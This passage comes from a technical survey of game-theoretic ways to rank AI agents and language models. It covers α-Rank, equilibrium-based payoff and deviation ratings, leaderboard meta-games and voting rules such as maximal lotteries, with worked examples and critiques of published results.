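Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. The right value depends on the payoffs, since multiplying all of them by 100, as happens when win rates are entered as percentages instead of fractions, has the same effect as multiplying α by 100. The documentation for OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, uses α = 100 in its examples and suggests trying a range of values when one does not know how large the payoffs can be.

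The Go programs show a weakness of this procedure. The value version ranks first, the policy version second and Zen third at α = 0.1, 1 and 10, so a researcher who looked only at the order might stop increasing α. But the three programs tie in the limit, and their scores do not all round to 0.33 until α reaches about 25. It is therefore safer to wait until the scores have settled.

Large values of α can also cause numerical problems. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic can't represent numbers above about e^709. With 50 members and a payoff difference of 1, the term e^(*m*αΔ) passes that limit when α is a little over 14. The program then rounds the probabilities of the least likely takeovers to zero. In a game with one sink component this does little harm, because the true probabilities are already close to zero.

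With several sink components, these tiny probabilities determine how the score is divided, and rounding can make the result wrong at much lower values of α. In the concert game where both people prefer Bach, a mutant leads the pair away from Stravinsky with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ at α = 1. Double precision keeps only about 16 significant digits, so the probability of staying is computed as exactly 1 for both concerts. A standard routine for finding the stationary distribution can then return almost any split of the score between them.

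### Tests on Go, chess, football and poker

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to several sets of agents, using one simulated population for Go, chess and football and several for poker.

The Go experiment used seven versions of AlphaGo. The full program beat all the others and scored 1.0, while the other six tied at zero. The set did not include Zen, so the cycle from the earlier example was absent. Tuyls and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about these programs by plotting the dynamics of three programs at a time, which requires 35 plots for seven programs. α-Rank needs only one calculation, but it leaves six very different programs in a tie. To find the second best, a user would have to look at the scores for a smaller α or remove the winner and run the method again.

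The chess test used 56 snapshots from the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Only six had scores that did not round to zero:

| Share of training completed | α-Rank score |
|---|---|
| **99.4%** | 0.39 |
| **93.9%** | 0.22 |
| **98.7%** | 0.19 |
| **94.7%** | 0.14 |
| **86.4%** | 0.05 |
| **88.8%** | 0.01 |

The final snapshot ranked first, but the snapshot at 86.4 per cent outranked several later ones, including those at 90.3 and 93.3 per cent. The researchers also compared α-Rank with the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium at each stage of training. Both gave most weight to recent snapshots, although they disagreed about some individual ones, and older snapshots occasionally returned to the top group. Snapshots from one training run can be very similar, so the number saved at each stage may have affected these scores in the same way that clones do.

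In the football test, ten agents played two-against-two matches in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The response graph contained many cycles. Six agents survived in the limit, with scores of 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04. The top three were the agents that the football environment's creators had singled out as the strongest.

For Kuhn poker with three and four players, the agents were trained by fictitious play, which starts with random play and in each later round adds an approximate best response to the opponents' earlier agents. Agents from rounds 0 to 3 gave 64 combinations for three players and 256 for four. The top three-player combination, with the round-2 agent in the first seat and round-3 agents in the other two, scored 0.22. Round-3 agents in all three seats came second with 0.14. Adding up the published scores shows that the third player used the round-3 agent at least 74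 per cent of the time. With four players, the scores were spread more evenly, and the top combination scored only 0.08.

The last test used the Leduc poker table with penalties for illegal moves. Each player had three agents, and α-Rank gave the entire score to one of the nine combinations. This result agreed with the earlier analysis by Tuyls and colleagues, who had found several equilibria and had to choose between them by hand.

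These tests had no independently known ranking against which to check α-Rank's results. They do show that α-Rank can handle more players than Nash averaging, and that its results are broadly consistent with how long the agents had trained.

### How the number of combinations grows

Omidshafiei and colleagues call α-Rank tractable because the time to find the stationary distribution grows at most with the cube of the number of combinations. Most entries of the transition matrix are also zero, since only one player switches at a time. With six players and four agents each, the matrix has 4,096 rows, and each row has at most 19 non-zero entries.

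Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *αᵅ-Rank*, object that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. With *N* players and *k* agents each, there are *k*^*N* combinations. They liken the claim to calling the travelling salesman problem easy because one can quickly search a list of all possible routes. Such a search is quick only relative to the length of the list, which is enormous. They also conjecture that finding the top combination is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They base this on seeing no quick way to check a proposed winner, which is not a proof.

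Some of their cost estimates are too high. They put the cost of constructing the transition matrix for 20 players with eight agents each at about $1 trillion, but their own formula for the number of operations, at the computing price they quote, gives about $72,000. Storage would be a much bigger obstacle, because even one eight-byte number for each of the 8²⁰ combinations would take about nine billion gigabytes. They also estimate that a payoff table for Go would cost $207 million, but this is based on the cost of training the agents, which researchers ranking existing programs don't have to pay again.

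The main objection, that α-Rank has *k*^*N* states, still stands for games with many players. It applies equally to other methods that need a complete payoff table, because the table also has *k*^*N* cells. It hardly matters for ordinary two-player rankings, because the one-population version has only one state per agent. The 56 chess programs, for example, needed only a 56 × 56 matrix.

Yang and colleagues' own method, αᵅ-Rank, avoids storing the whole matrix. It estimates the stationary distribution by solving an optimisation problem, finding the vector *x* that minimises the difference between *x* and *xC*, and it updates the estimate using one randomly chosen combination at a time. On random matrices with 10,000 rows, it was about 1,000 times faster than OpenSpiel's version of α-Rank and used half the memory.

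The estimate still needs one number for each combination, so the researchers added a shortcut for larger games. It starts with a few agents per player, finds the top-ranked combination, adds each player's best response to it, and repeats until there are no new agents to add. In a driving simulation with five cars and five driving styles, which give 3,125 combinations, it correctly ranked the combination of five sensible drivers first. The largest test, with about 33 million combinations, was a model of a magnet with 25 particles that each point up or down.

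In the worst case, the shortcut includes every agent and saves nothing. A poor choice of starting agents can also make it miss the true winner, so Yang and colleagues run it from several starting points. The shortcut returns the best combination it finds and does not rank the rest.

### Does the response graph predict long-run behaviour?

Omidshafiei and colleagues chose sink components because they wanted a simple substitute for the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in very large populations. In these dynamics, the share of the population that uses an agent grows when the agent earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less. If *x*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share, *u*ᵢ its current payoff and ū the average payoff, then

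d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − ū).

The shares may settle, cycle or behave chaotically, so ranking agents by following them directly is often impractical. Mathematicians instead look for chain components, which are sets of states in which the dynamics, with arbitrarily small jumps along the way, can lead from any state to any other. A sink chain component is one that such jumps cannot lead out of.

Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that if a sink chain component attracts all nearby states, it contains at least one sink component of the response graph, but they did not prove that sink chain components always exist. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that they always exist under the replicator dynamics and that each one contains a sink component. They also showed that sink chain components and sink components correspond one-to-one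 in two-player zero-sum games. They conjectured that this holds in every game, and wrote that a proof would greatly strengthen the case for α-Rank.

*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved the conjecture with a three-player game whose response graph has two sink components, although the replicator dynamics have only one attractor, a smallest set that draws in all nearby states. In the important part of the game, each player has two options. Every player would gain by switching from combination *a*, which belongs to one sink component, while nobody would gain by switching from combination *b*, which belongs to the other. No series of improving switches by one player at a time leads from *a* to *b*.

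But players in the replicator dynamics can all change gradually at once. If all three put the same weight *w* on their second option, then

d*w*/d*t* = *w*(1 − *w*)(2*w* − 1)².

This is never negative, and it is zero only when *w* is 0, ½ or 1. Combination *a* is *w* = 0 and combination *b* is *w* = 1. A state just above *w* = 0 drifts up to ½, and any push beyond ½, however small, sends it on to *w* = 1. Any attractor that contains *a* must therefore contain *b*. α-Rank misses this route because it allows only one population to change at a time.

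Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a counterexample in a two-player game that is not zero-sum. They gave a condition under which the sink components of a two-player game do determine its attractors. The condition is quick to check from the two-by-two blocks of the table, and every two-player zero-sum game satisfies it. The failures therefore occur among the many-player and general-sum games for which α-Rank offers the most over Nash averaging.

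Later work has clarified when the graph is enough. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that a sink component consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor of the replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, proved for a wider family of learning methods, which includes the replicator dynamics, that improving switches cannot lead out of the set of pure combinations contained in a stable outcome. The converse holds if the set consists of every combination of some subset of each player's options, but it can fail for other sets. In one three-player game, no improving switch leads out of a certain set of combinations, but players who start close to it still drift away.

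Abbadi and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees stability, but checking it requires the sizes of the payoffs. In the limit of large α, α-Rank discards those sizes, so it cannot always tell a stable group from an unstable one.

Even where the graph correctly identifies the surviving agents, α-Rank's scores can differ from the agents' average shares under the replicator dynamics. For the three Go programs, with win rates as payoffs, the shares keep cycling and none approaches zero, so the average growth rate of each share over a long period must be zero. Each program must therefore win half its games against the average mixture, and only the Nash equilibrium has that property. So the value version's average share is its Nash weight of 0.625, whereas its α-Rank score in the limit is only a third.

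## Equilibrium ratings for games with many players, roles or unequal payoffs

α-Rank can rank agents in games where Nash averaging does not work, but copies of an agent distort its scores. Other researchers have kept the idea of rating agents at an equilibrium and replaced Nash's definition with a looser one.

### Where Nash averaging breaks down

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

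| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Straight** | +1, −1 | −12, −12 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and both options then earn −1/12 on average.

The ratings depend on which equilibrium one uses. Against a driver who always goes straight, swerving earns −1 and going straight earns −12. Against a driver who always swerves, swerving earns 0 and going straight earns +1. In the mixed equilibrium, both options earn the same expected payoff.

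The equilibria are also not interchangeable. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can use their strategy from any equilibrium without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. In Chicken, which is not zero-sum, the drivers crash if each follows the equilibrium in which they themselves go straight.

Choosing the equilibrium with the most entropy does not solve the problem, because adding copies of an option can change which equilibrium is chosen. In the original game, the mixed equilibrium has a total entropy of 0.574 and the other two have zero. Now suppose "straight" appears twice on each driver's list. In the one-sided equilibria, the driver who goes straight can split the probability equally between the two copies, which gives an entropy of 0.693. The mixed equilibrium's entropy rises only to 0.689. The rule therefore selects a one-sided equilibrium, and the two options no longer tie.

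Nash equilibria can also be hard to compute. Marris and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can approximate them to high precision in a reasonable time for every general-sum game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

The two drivers would do better with a traffic light that shows green to one and red to the other, as decided by a coin toss. The driver who sees red knows that the other will go straight, so going straight too would give −12 instead of the −1 from swerving. The driver who sees green would get 0 instead of 1 by swerving. Neither gains by disobeying the light, and each gets 0 on average, slightly more than the −1/12 of the mixed Nash equilibrium.

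This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. A device draws a combination of choices from a known probability distribution and privately sends each player their part, and no player gains by departing from it. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent. In the concert example, combining the two equilibria with separate coin tosses did not produce another equilibrium, but combining them with one shared toss does, because both people then always go to the same concert.

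In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide whether to follow the device before hearing its recommendation. Let σ(*a*) be the probability of the combination *a*, and let *a*₋ₚ be the choices of everyone except player *p*. The deviation gain of an option *a*′ is what player *p* would gain on average by always using it while the others kept following the device:

δₚ(*a*′) = Σₐ σ(*a*) [*u*ₚ(*a*′, *a*₋ₚ) − *u*ₚ(*a*)].

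The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player has an option with a positive deviation gain. It is a correlated equilibrium if this holds separately for each recommendation a player might receive.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Suppose the device always gives both players the same recommendation, with rock, paper and scissors equally likely, so every round is a draw. A player who commits to paper in advance wins, loses and draws equally often, so nobody gains by opting out beforehand. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has rock too, and should switch to paper. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

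Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both definitions, so both kinds of equilibrium always exist. Because their conditions are linear in σ, any weighted average of two equilibria of the same kind is also an equilibrium of that kind, and a linear program can find one. Choosing the one with maximum entropy again gives a unique equilibrium of each kind.

### Payoff ratings

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, proposed rating each option by its average payoff on the occasions when the device recommends it:

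*r*ₚ(*a*ₚ) = Σ *u*ₚ(*a*ₚ, *a*₋ₚ) σ(*a*₋ₚ | *a*ₚ),

where σ(*a*₋ₚ | *a*ₚ) is the probability of the others' choices given that player *p* hears *a*ₚ. They call this a payoff rating.

The formula works with any joint distribution, and the ratings depend on which one is used. If every combination is equally likely, the payoff rating is the ordinary average. When each program's games against itself are included as draws, the three Go programs average 0.60 (policy version), 0.53 (value version) and 0.37 (Zen). If the distribution is the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the payoff rating equals the Nash averaging rating, and the three programs tie at 0.50.

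For larger games, Marris and colleagues recommend a maximum-entropy coarse correlated equilibrium close to the strictest one, which makes the largest gain from deviating as small as possible. They don't use the strictest one itself because they want every combination to keep some probability, and an option that the device never recommends has no payoff rating. Allowing larger gains from deviating moves the ratings smoothly towards ordinary averages.

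In the concert example, the device sends both people to the same concert, so Bach rates 3 and Stravinsky 2 for the person who prefers Bach. In Chicken, the strictest equilibrium works like a traffic light. Going straight rates close to +1 and swerving close to −1, because the device tells a driver to go straight only when the other will swerve. The rating measures how well an option works when everyone follows the device, so it is a poor guide for a driver who cannot see the signal.

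The researchers proved that copies of an option receive equal ratings, but adding a copy can still change the ratings of other options. They suggest deleting duplicates first, or giving less weight to options with similar payoffs. For Nash and correlated equilibria, they also proved that an option never rates below one that it matches or beats in every situation. They give no such proof for the coarse correlated equilibria they recommend.

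Their examples from sport show how much influence a third player can have. In the example based on the 2018/19 Premier League season, one player picked the home club, another picked the away club, and a third bet on "home" or "away". Leicester and Crystal Palace, both mid-table, got the top ratings as away clubs. But each club hosts every other club only once a season, so each result comes from a single match.

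In a tennis example, two players chose among Djokovic, Federer and Nadal, and a third chose the court surface and earned more when the match was close. Matches were closest on grass, so grass received most of the weight, and Djokovic ranked first. Only 12 of the 144 matches in the data were on grass, compared with 84 on hard courts. A surface player who earned more from one-sided matches would have favoured different courts.

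### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues wanted ratings that copies of an option could not affect in any game. Selecting an equilibrium by entropy does not achieve this, because entropy depends on the number of options. They therefore select the deviation gains directly and use them as the ratings. An option's deviation rating is how much a player would gain, or usually lose, by always using that option while everyone else followed the device.

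The procedure works in rounds:

1. Find the joint distribution that makes the largest deviation gain, over all players and options, as small as possible.
2. Identify the options whose gains cannot go below that level without raising another gain above it. Record the level as their final rating and hold it fixed.
3. Repeat with the remaining options until every option has a rating.

Each round is a linear program that minimises *t* subject to δₚ(*a*′) ≤ *t* for every option without a rating. Each round rates at least one option, so the number of rounds is at most the total number of options. The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players, as it does for α-Rank.

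In Chicken, the first round selects the traffic-light equilibrium. A driver who always swerves loses 1 point half of the time, so swerving gets a rating of −0.5. No other distribution makes the larger of the two drivers' gains lower than −0.5. In the second round, going straight gets a rating of −5.5, because a driver who always goes straight loses 11 points half of the time. Deviation ratings therefore rank swerving first, while payoff ratings rank going straight first, even though both use the same equilibrium.

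Every game has a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a solution always exists and no rating is above zero. The joint distribution may not be unique, but a linear program has only one optimal value. The procedure uses the program's dual variables to find which options to fix. Each dual variable measures how much the optimum would improve if its constraint were loosened. A constraint with a non-zero dual variable is tight in every optimal solution, so the choice of solution does not affect the rating.

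Marris and colleagues prove several properties from the formula for the deviation gain:

- **Clone invariance.** A copy has the same deviation gain as its original, and repeating a number in a list does not change the list's maximum. Sharing the original's probability with the copy does not create any new combination of gains either.
- **Dominance.** If one option does at least as well as another whatever the other players do, its deviation gain is at least as high under every distribution, and so is its rating.
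- **Insensitivity to offsets.** The formula uses only differences between a player's payoffs against the same opponents. If every model scores ten points lower on a hard prompt, the ratings stay the same.

The last property does not extend to changes of scale. The procedure compares gains across players, so multiplying one player's payoffs by ten can change which distribution it finds. The players' payoffs therefore need to be in comparable units.

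The paper also states that adding an agent that chooses at random between existing agents leaves their ratings unchanged, but this is not always true. Suppose that A and B draw with each other, as do C and D. C wins 40 per cent of its games against A and 20 per cent against B, while D wins 20 per cent against A and 40 per cent against B. With one half subtracted from each win rate, A and B rate 0, and C and D tie at −0.20. Now add an agent that tosses a coin before each match to decide whether to play as A or as C. Its rating is halfway between theirs and therefore above C's, so the procedure lowers it, which reduces C's rating to −0.27 and raises D's to −0.13. The proof treats the new agent's constraint as redundant, which is correct in the first round but not after A's rating is fixed.

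In two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, deviation ratings equal the Nash averaging ratings minus the value of the game, so the three Go programs tie at zero again. With several equilibria, the two methods can differ. Nash averaging ratings can then change when an agent is copied, a flaw that deviation ratings repair. In an earlier example, A and B drew with each other, A beat C 60 per cent of the time, and B beat C 80 per cent of the time. Adding a second copy of B lowered C's Nash averaging rating from −0.20 to −0.23, but C's deviation rating is −0.30 with or without the copy.

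### Experiments with deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues first used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same choice. They filled the population with random mixtures of the three choices. When most of the mixtures were close to paper, average scores favoured scissors, but deviation ratings still gave all the strategies the same score.

They then rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. Two players each chose a model and a third chose a task. Each model player earned its model's score minus the other model's, and the task player earned the absolute difference. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, each with a different task as its particular strength. Average scores and Elo gave nearly the same ratings, and both separated these four models.

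On Atari, the same kind of three-player game produced a tie between Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2. The human baseline ranked 7th of 20, up from 18th by average score, because it did relatively well on games that were hard for most of the learning agents.

The researchers also tested whether the ratings could help improve a population. They began with eight random policies per player, and in each round they discarded the lowest-rated quarter and added new random policies. They measured progress by how much the players could gain by leaving the population's equilibrium for any policy in the full game. In three-player Kuhn poker, selecting by either average scores or deviation ratings reduced this gain. In Sheriff, a general-sum negotiation game, only selecting by deviation ratings did. Average payoffs developed similarly under both methods. The evidence is limited because the test covered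 only two small games.

### A game of prompts and models

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena let anyone submit a prompt and compare two models' answers. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* turns this into a game with a prompt player and two model players, the king and the rebel. The king earns between −1 and +1, depending on how its model's answer compares with the rebel's. The prompt player earns the absolute value of the king's payoff, so it does best with prompts that separate the two models. The rebel earns the negative of the king's payoff, except that it gets −1 for picking the same model as the king.

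Redundant prompts can change Elo ratings. Suppose that model X always beats model Y on one prompt and always loses to it on another. If each prompt is submitted once, the models tie under Elo. If people submit the second prompt nine times and the first once, X wins a tenth of the comparisons and falls 382 Elo points behind Y. In a game with a prompt player, any clone-invariant rating still ties the two models, because the nine copies count as one prompt.

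In the earlier experiment with 17 models and copied prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell in the Elo ranking but stayed first in the equilibrium ranking. The researchers also added up to 1,000 near-copies, made by changing the payoffs of copied prompts by up to 0.01. The guarantee does not cover near-copies, but the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually.

This game shows how much the choice of Nash equilibrium can matter. The researchers found 80 equilibria in which no player randomises. Each combines one of five prompts with a particular model as king (Gemini 1.5 Pro for two prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two and Gemini 1.5 Flash for one) and any of the other 16 models as the rebel. The researchers also computed 128 mixed equilibria, each with different ratings.

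The method selects an equilibrium by starting with a logit equilibrium at a high temperature and following it as the temperature falls towards zero. The path starts from the distribution that maximises affinity entropy, so exact copies of a strategy do not affect it. In a test of what happens when players fail to agree on which equilibrium to use, the selected equilibrium gave them the highest total payoff of the 128 equilibria.

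With a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged every comparison and may have favoured its own answers, so its high ranking is weak evidence of its quality.

The researchers also simulated developers who keep releasing whichever model would get the highest rating. With Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the initial prompts tested most, whereas with equilibrium ratings they improved across a wider range of skills.

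### Werewolf on Game Arena

In 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used a similar game to rank eight language models at Werewolf on Game Arena. Each match has two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. A model's simple win rate depends partly on the roles it happened to get, because the two teams do not win equally often.

In their meta-game, one player picks a role and two players pick models A and B. If *v*(A, role) is A's win rate in that role, the payoffs are

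*u*_A = *v*(A, role) − *v*(B, role), *u*_B = −*u*_A and *u*_role = |*u*_A|.

The researchers compute the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium and rate each model by its average performance against the opponent-role pairs this equilibrium produces. They chose it over a Nash equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium might put all its weight on one role, which would make the ratings sensitive to chance results in that role. But a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium is not clone-invariant in general, so entering several similar models could affect the ratings.

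Before solving the game, they adjust the win rates for noise. They treat each win rate as normally distributed and calculate the probability that model A's is higher than model B's. This probability should be close to one half when there are too few data to separate the models. But for a win rate *v* they give the standard deviation as √(*v*(1 − *v*)), which is the standard deviation of a single match's result. With that formula, win rates of 60 and 50 per cent give a probability of 56 per cent, however many games the models have played. On average, each model played about 3,900 games as the seer, enough that the probability should be practically 100 per cent. As described, the adjustment shrinks all the differences but does not give less weight to roles with fewer games.

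The table shows the published ratings with 95 per cent intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples, beside Elo ratings that the researchers fitted to pairwise comparisons of the same games:

| | Equilibrium rating (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| **Gemini 3 Flash Preview** | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| **GPT-5.2** | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
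| **Claude Opus 4.5** | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning** | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| **Grok 4** | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| **GPT-5 mini** | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

Both methods and the two voting rules tested rank the models in the same order. This is unsurprising, because the pairwise results contained no cycles.

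Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that the equilibrium ratings separate the models more clearly than OpenSkill or a group version of Elo. But the pairwise Elo ratings in the table separate them just as well. Under both pairwise Elo and the equilibrium ratings, three of the seven pairs of neighbouring models have intervals that do not overlap. The equilibrium ratings separate Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Elo intervals overlap slightly, while Elo separates Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini.

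The researchers also value the breakdown by role, which showed that some models were weak as the seer. But a plain table of the win rates for each role, which are the input to the meta-game, would have shown the same weakness. The equilibrium adds a way of weighting the roles and opponents. This weighting didn't change the order here, and it could hardly have changed first place, because a separate analysis found that replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team's results in every role.

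### Rewarding roles that separate the models

The weights would matter more if different models were best in different roles. Suppose that model X wins 15 percentage points more often than model Y as a villager, a werewolf or the doctor, but 5 points less often as the seer. X is then better in seven of the eight seats and 12.5 points ahead on average across all eight. But if we apply deviation ratings to the game with the payoffs above, X and Y tie at −2.1 points each.

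One reason is that the three roles in which X is better have identical results, so clone invariance treats them as a single role. The other is that the reward for separating the models has no effect when both model players choose Y. Two copies of Y always have the same win rate as each other, so the role player earns nothing in any role and has no reason to switch. The equilibrium puts 75 per cent of its weight on this outcome in the seer's role. In the game with prompts, the rebel's penalty for matching the king's model is meant to discourage this kind of outcome. The Werewolf payoffs have no such penalty, although a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium may weight the roles differently from deviation ratings.

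Noise can also make a role appear to separate models that are equally good. The role player's payoff is the absolute difference between two models' win rates, so a chance difference in either direction raises it. Two models that each have a 50% chance of winning a game in a role will differ by 5.6 percentage points on average after 100 games each, and by 0.6 points after 10,000. Rare roles therefore tend to look more informative than common ones.

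Rewarding separation does avoid a weakness of the agents-against-tasks version of Nash averaging, in which the task player may choose tasks that no agent can do. It also makes sense when the mix of tasks is arbitrary, as on a leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts. But in Werewolf, the rules fix how often each role occurs, and no opponent can choose a model's role. Someone who wants to know which model will win most often can average each model's win rates over the roles, with a weight of four for villager, two for werewolf, and one each for seer and doctor.

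## Ranking agents by voting rules

Nash averaging and deviation ratings need payoffs in comparable units, which is awkward when one task is scored in points and another in time. Voting rules need only the order in which the agents placed. Lanctot and colleagues proposed treating each agent as a candidate in an election and each match, game or task as a voter who casts a ballot ranking the agents. An Atari game ranks them by score, a seven-player game of Diplomacy ranks seven agents, and a game of Go ranks two.

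### Majorities and the Condorcet winner

Lanctot and colleagues use the example of three athletes who compete in five events:

| Athlete | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Event 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| **B** | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| **C** | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 2nd |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three. A candidate who beats every other candidate by a majority is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in 1785.

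Some popular methods tie A and C instead of choosing C. The Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, gives each agent six points. Elo rates them equally because each wins six of its ten pairwise comparisons. C wins both of its contests narrowly, while A loses narrowly to C but beats B by four events to one.

The three Go programs have no Condorcet winner, since each loses to one of the others. If each pair had played ten games with the win rates in the table, the value version would beat the policy version by a majority of 4 (seven wins to three), the policy version would beat Zen by a majority of 10, and Zen would beat the value version by a majority of 2.

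An agent's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats, plus half a point for each tie. All three programs tie with a score of 1. The rule ignores the size of the majorities, and adding copies of an agent can distort the ranking. With a second copy of the value version, Zen would score 2, each copy 1.5 and the policy version 1.

Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, does use the size of the majorities. It goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless doing so would create a cycle. For the Go programs, it accepts the policy version's win over Zen, then the value version's win over the policy version, and rejects Zen's win over the value version. The ranking from first to last is value, policy, Zen. This order agrees with 21 of the 30 games, more than any other.

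The rejected result is also the least certain of the three. With one more win against Zen, the value version would have been the Condorcet winner, and the ranking would have stayed the same. But if the value version had won less than 60 per cent of its games against the policy version, that result would have been the smallest majority. Ranked Pairs would then have rejected that result instead, and the value version would have dropped from first to last.

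The size of a majority also depends on how many games two agents play. A 60–40 record is a majority of 20, so it outranks a 10–0 record. Dividing by the number of games fixes this, but then a result from five games counts as much as one from 5,000.

### Maximal lotteries

Another way to handle a cycle is to give each agent a probability of winning. Let *M*(*x*, *y*) be the number of ballots that rank *x* above *y* minus the number that rank *y* above *x*. A set of probabilities *p* is a maximal lottery if

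Σₓ *p*(*x*) *M*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0 for every agent *y*.

In other words, if we draw an agent from *p* and compare it with any fixed rival, the average majority margin never favours the rival.

The Nash averaging team meets this condition when *M* is the payoff table. Since *M*(*y*, *x*) = −*M*(*x*, *y*), the game is again symmetric and zero-sum, so its equilibrium strategies are exactly the mixtures with an expected payoff of at least zero against every agent. A maximal lottery therefore always exists, and a linear program can find one.

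The idea is much older than Nash averaging. Germain Kreweras described it in a paper in a 1965 volume from seminars held in 1960 and 1962, and Peter Fishburn analysed it in 1984. Ma and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have also called it the von Neumann winner.

For the Go programs, the maximal lottery has the same probabilities as the Nash averaging team: 0.625 for the value version, 0.25 for Zen and 0.125 for the policy version. This is because, with ten games per pair, each majority is 20 times the corresponding entry in the table of win rates minus one half. The rankings still differ, because Nash averaging rates each program by its result against the team, which leaves all three tied, while Lanctot and colleagues rank agents by their probabilities in the lottery.

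Nash averaging and maximal lotteries use different tables when wins vary in size. In poker, Nash averaging uses average winnings, so one win of ten chips outweighs seven wins of one chip each. If each hand counts as one vote, the player with seven small wins has the majority. Nash averaging also selects the maximum-entropy equilibrium, whereas any equilibrium of the majority table is a maximal lottery.

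Both methods are designed to resist copied agents, but only Nash averaging ignores copied tasks. In an earlier example, agents A, B and C had scores on three tasks and on task 3b, a minor variant of task 3. On the first three tasks, A beats both B and C by two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner. Adding task 3b makes every pair tie at two votes each, and one more variant would make C the Condorcet winner. Nash averaging ties A and C for first with or without task 3b. Lanctot and colleagues wanted to let users count an important task several times, but somebody then has to decide which tasks should count as votes.

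Voting theorists use a broad definition of clones, which covers any group of agents that have the same relation to every agent outside the group. A new version of a program that always beats its predecessor, but otherwise has the same results, is therefore a clone. Lanctot and colleagues compare the rules by three properties:

| | Chooses a Condorcet winner | Resists cloned agents | Population consistency |
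|---|---|---|---|
| **Borda count** | No | No | Yes |
| **Copeland** | Yes | No | No |
| **Ranked Pairs** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Maximal lotteries** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Population consistency means that if two separate sets of voters choose the same winner, the combined set does too. For example, an agent that wins on a set of board games and on a set of card games should also win on the combined set. No deterministic rule can both satisfy population consistency and always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. Maximal lotteries can do both because they return a probability distribution over agents.

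### From a lottery to a full ranking

A maximal lottery often gives most agents a probability of zero, which leaves them unranked. Lanctot and colleagues solve this by repeating the calculation. They put every agent with a positive probability on the top level, remove those agents, find a maximal lottery for the rest, and continue until none remain. An agent's score is the number of levels below its own plus its probability within its level.

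If we add the full AlphaGo to the three Go programs, it beats them all and takes the top level alone, with a score of 2.00. The others share the level below, with scores of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Nash averaging would rate these three only on their few wins against AlphaGo, but the repeated method compares them with one another.

The method sorted the 25 language models in AgentBench into 17 levels. GPT-4 was alone on the top level, although Nash averaging had tied it with GPT-3.5-turbo. The first six levels each contained one model, and the seventh contained two, ChatGLM and text-bison-001, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. The overall benchmark score of the sixth-level model, text-davinci-002, differed from text-bison-001's by only 0.07, but text-davinci-002 outperformed both seventh-level models on more tasks.

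The order within a level is less trustworthy than the levels themselves, because adding copies of an agent can change the order even when the other agents' probabilities stay the same. If somebody enters three copies of AlphaGo's value version and the lottery divides its probability equally among them, each copy has 0.21, and Zen, still at 0.25, moves into first place.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

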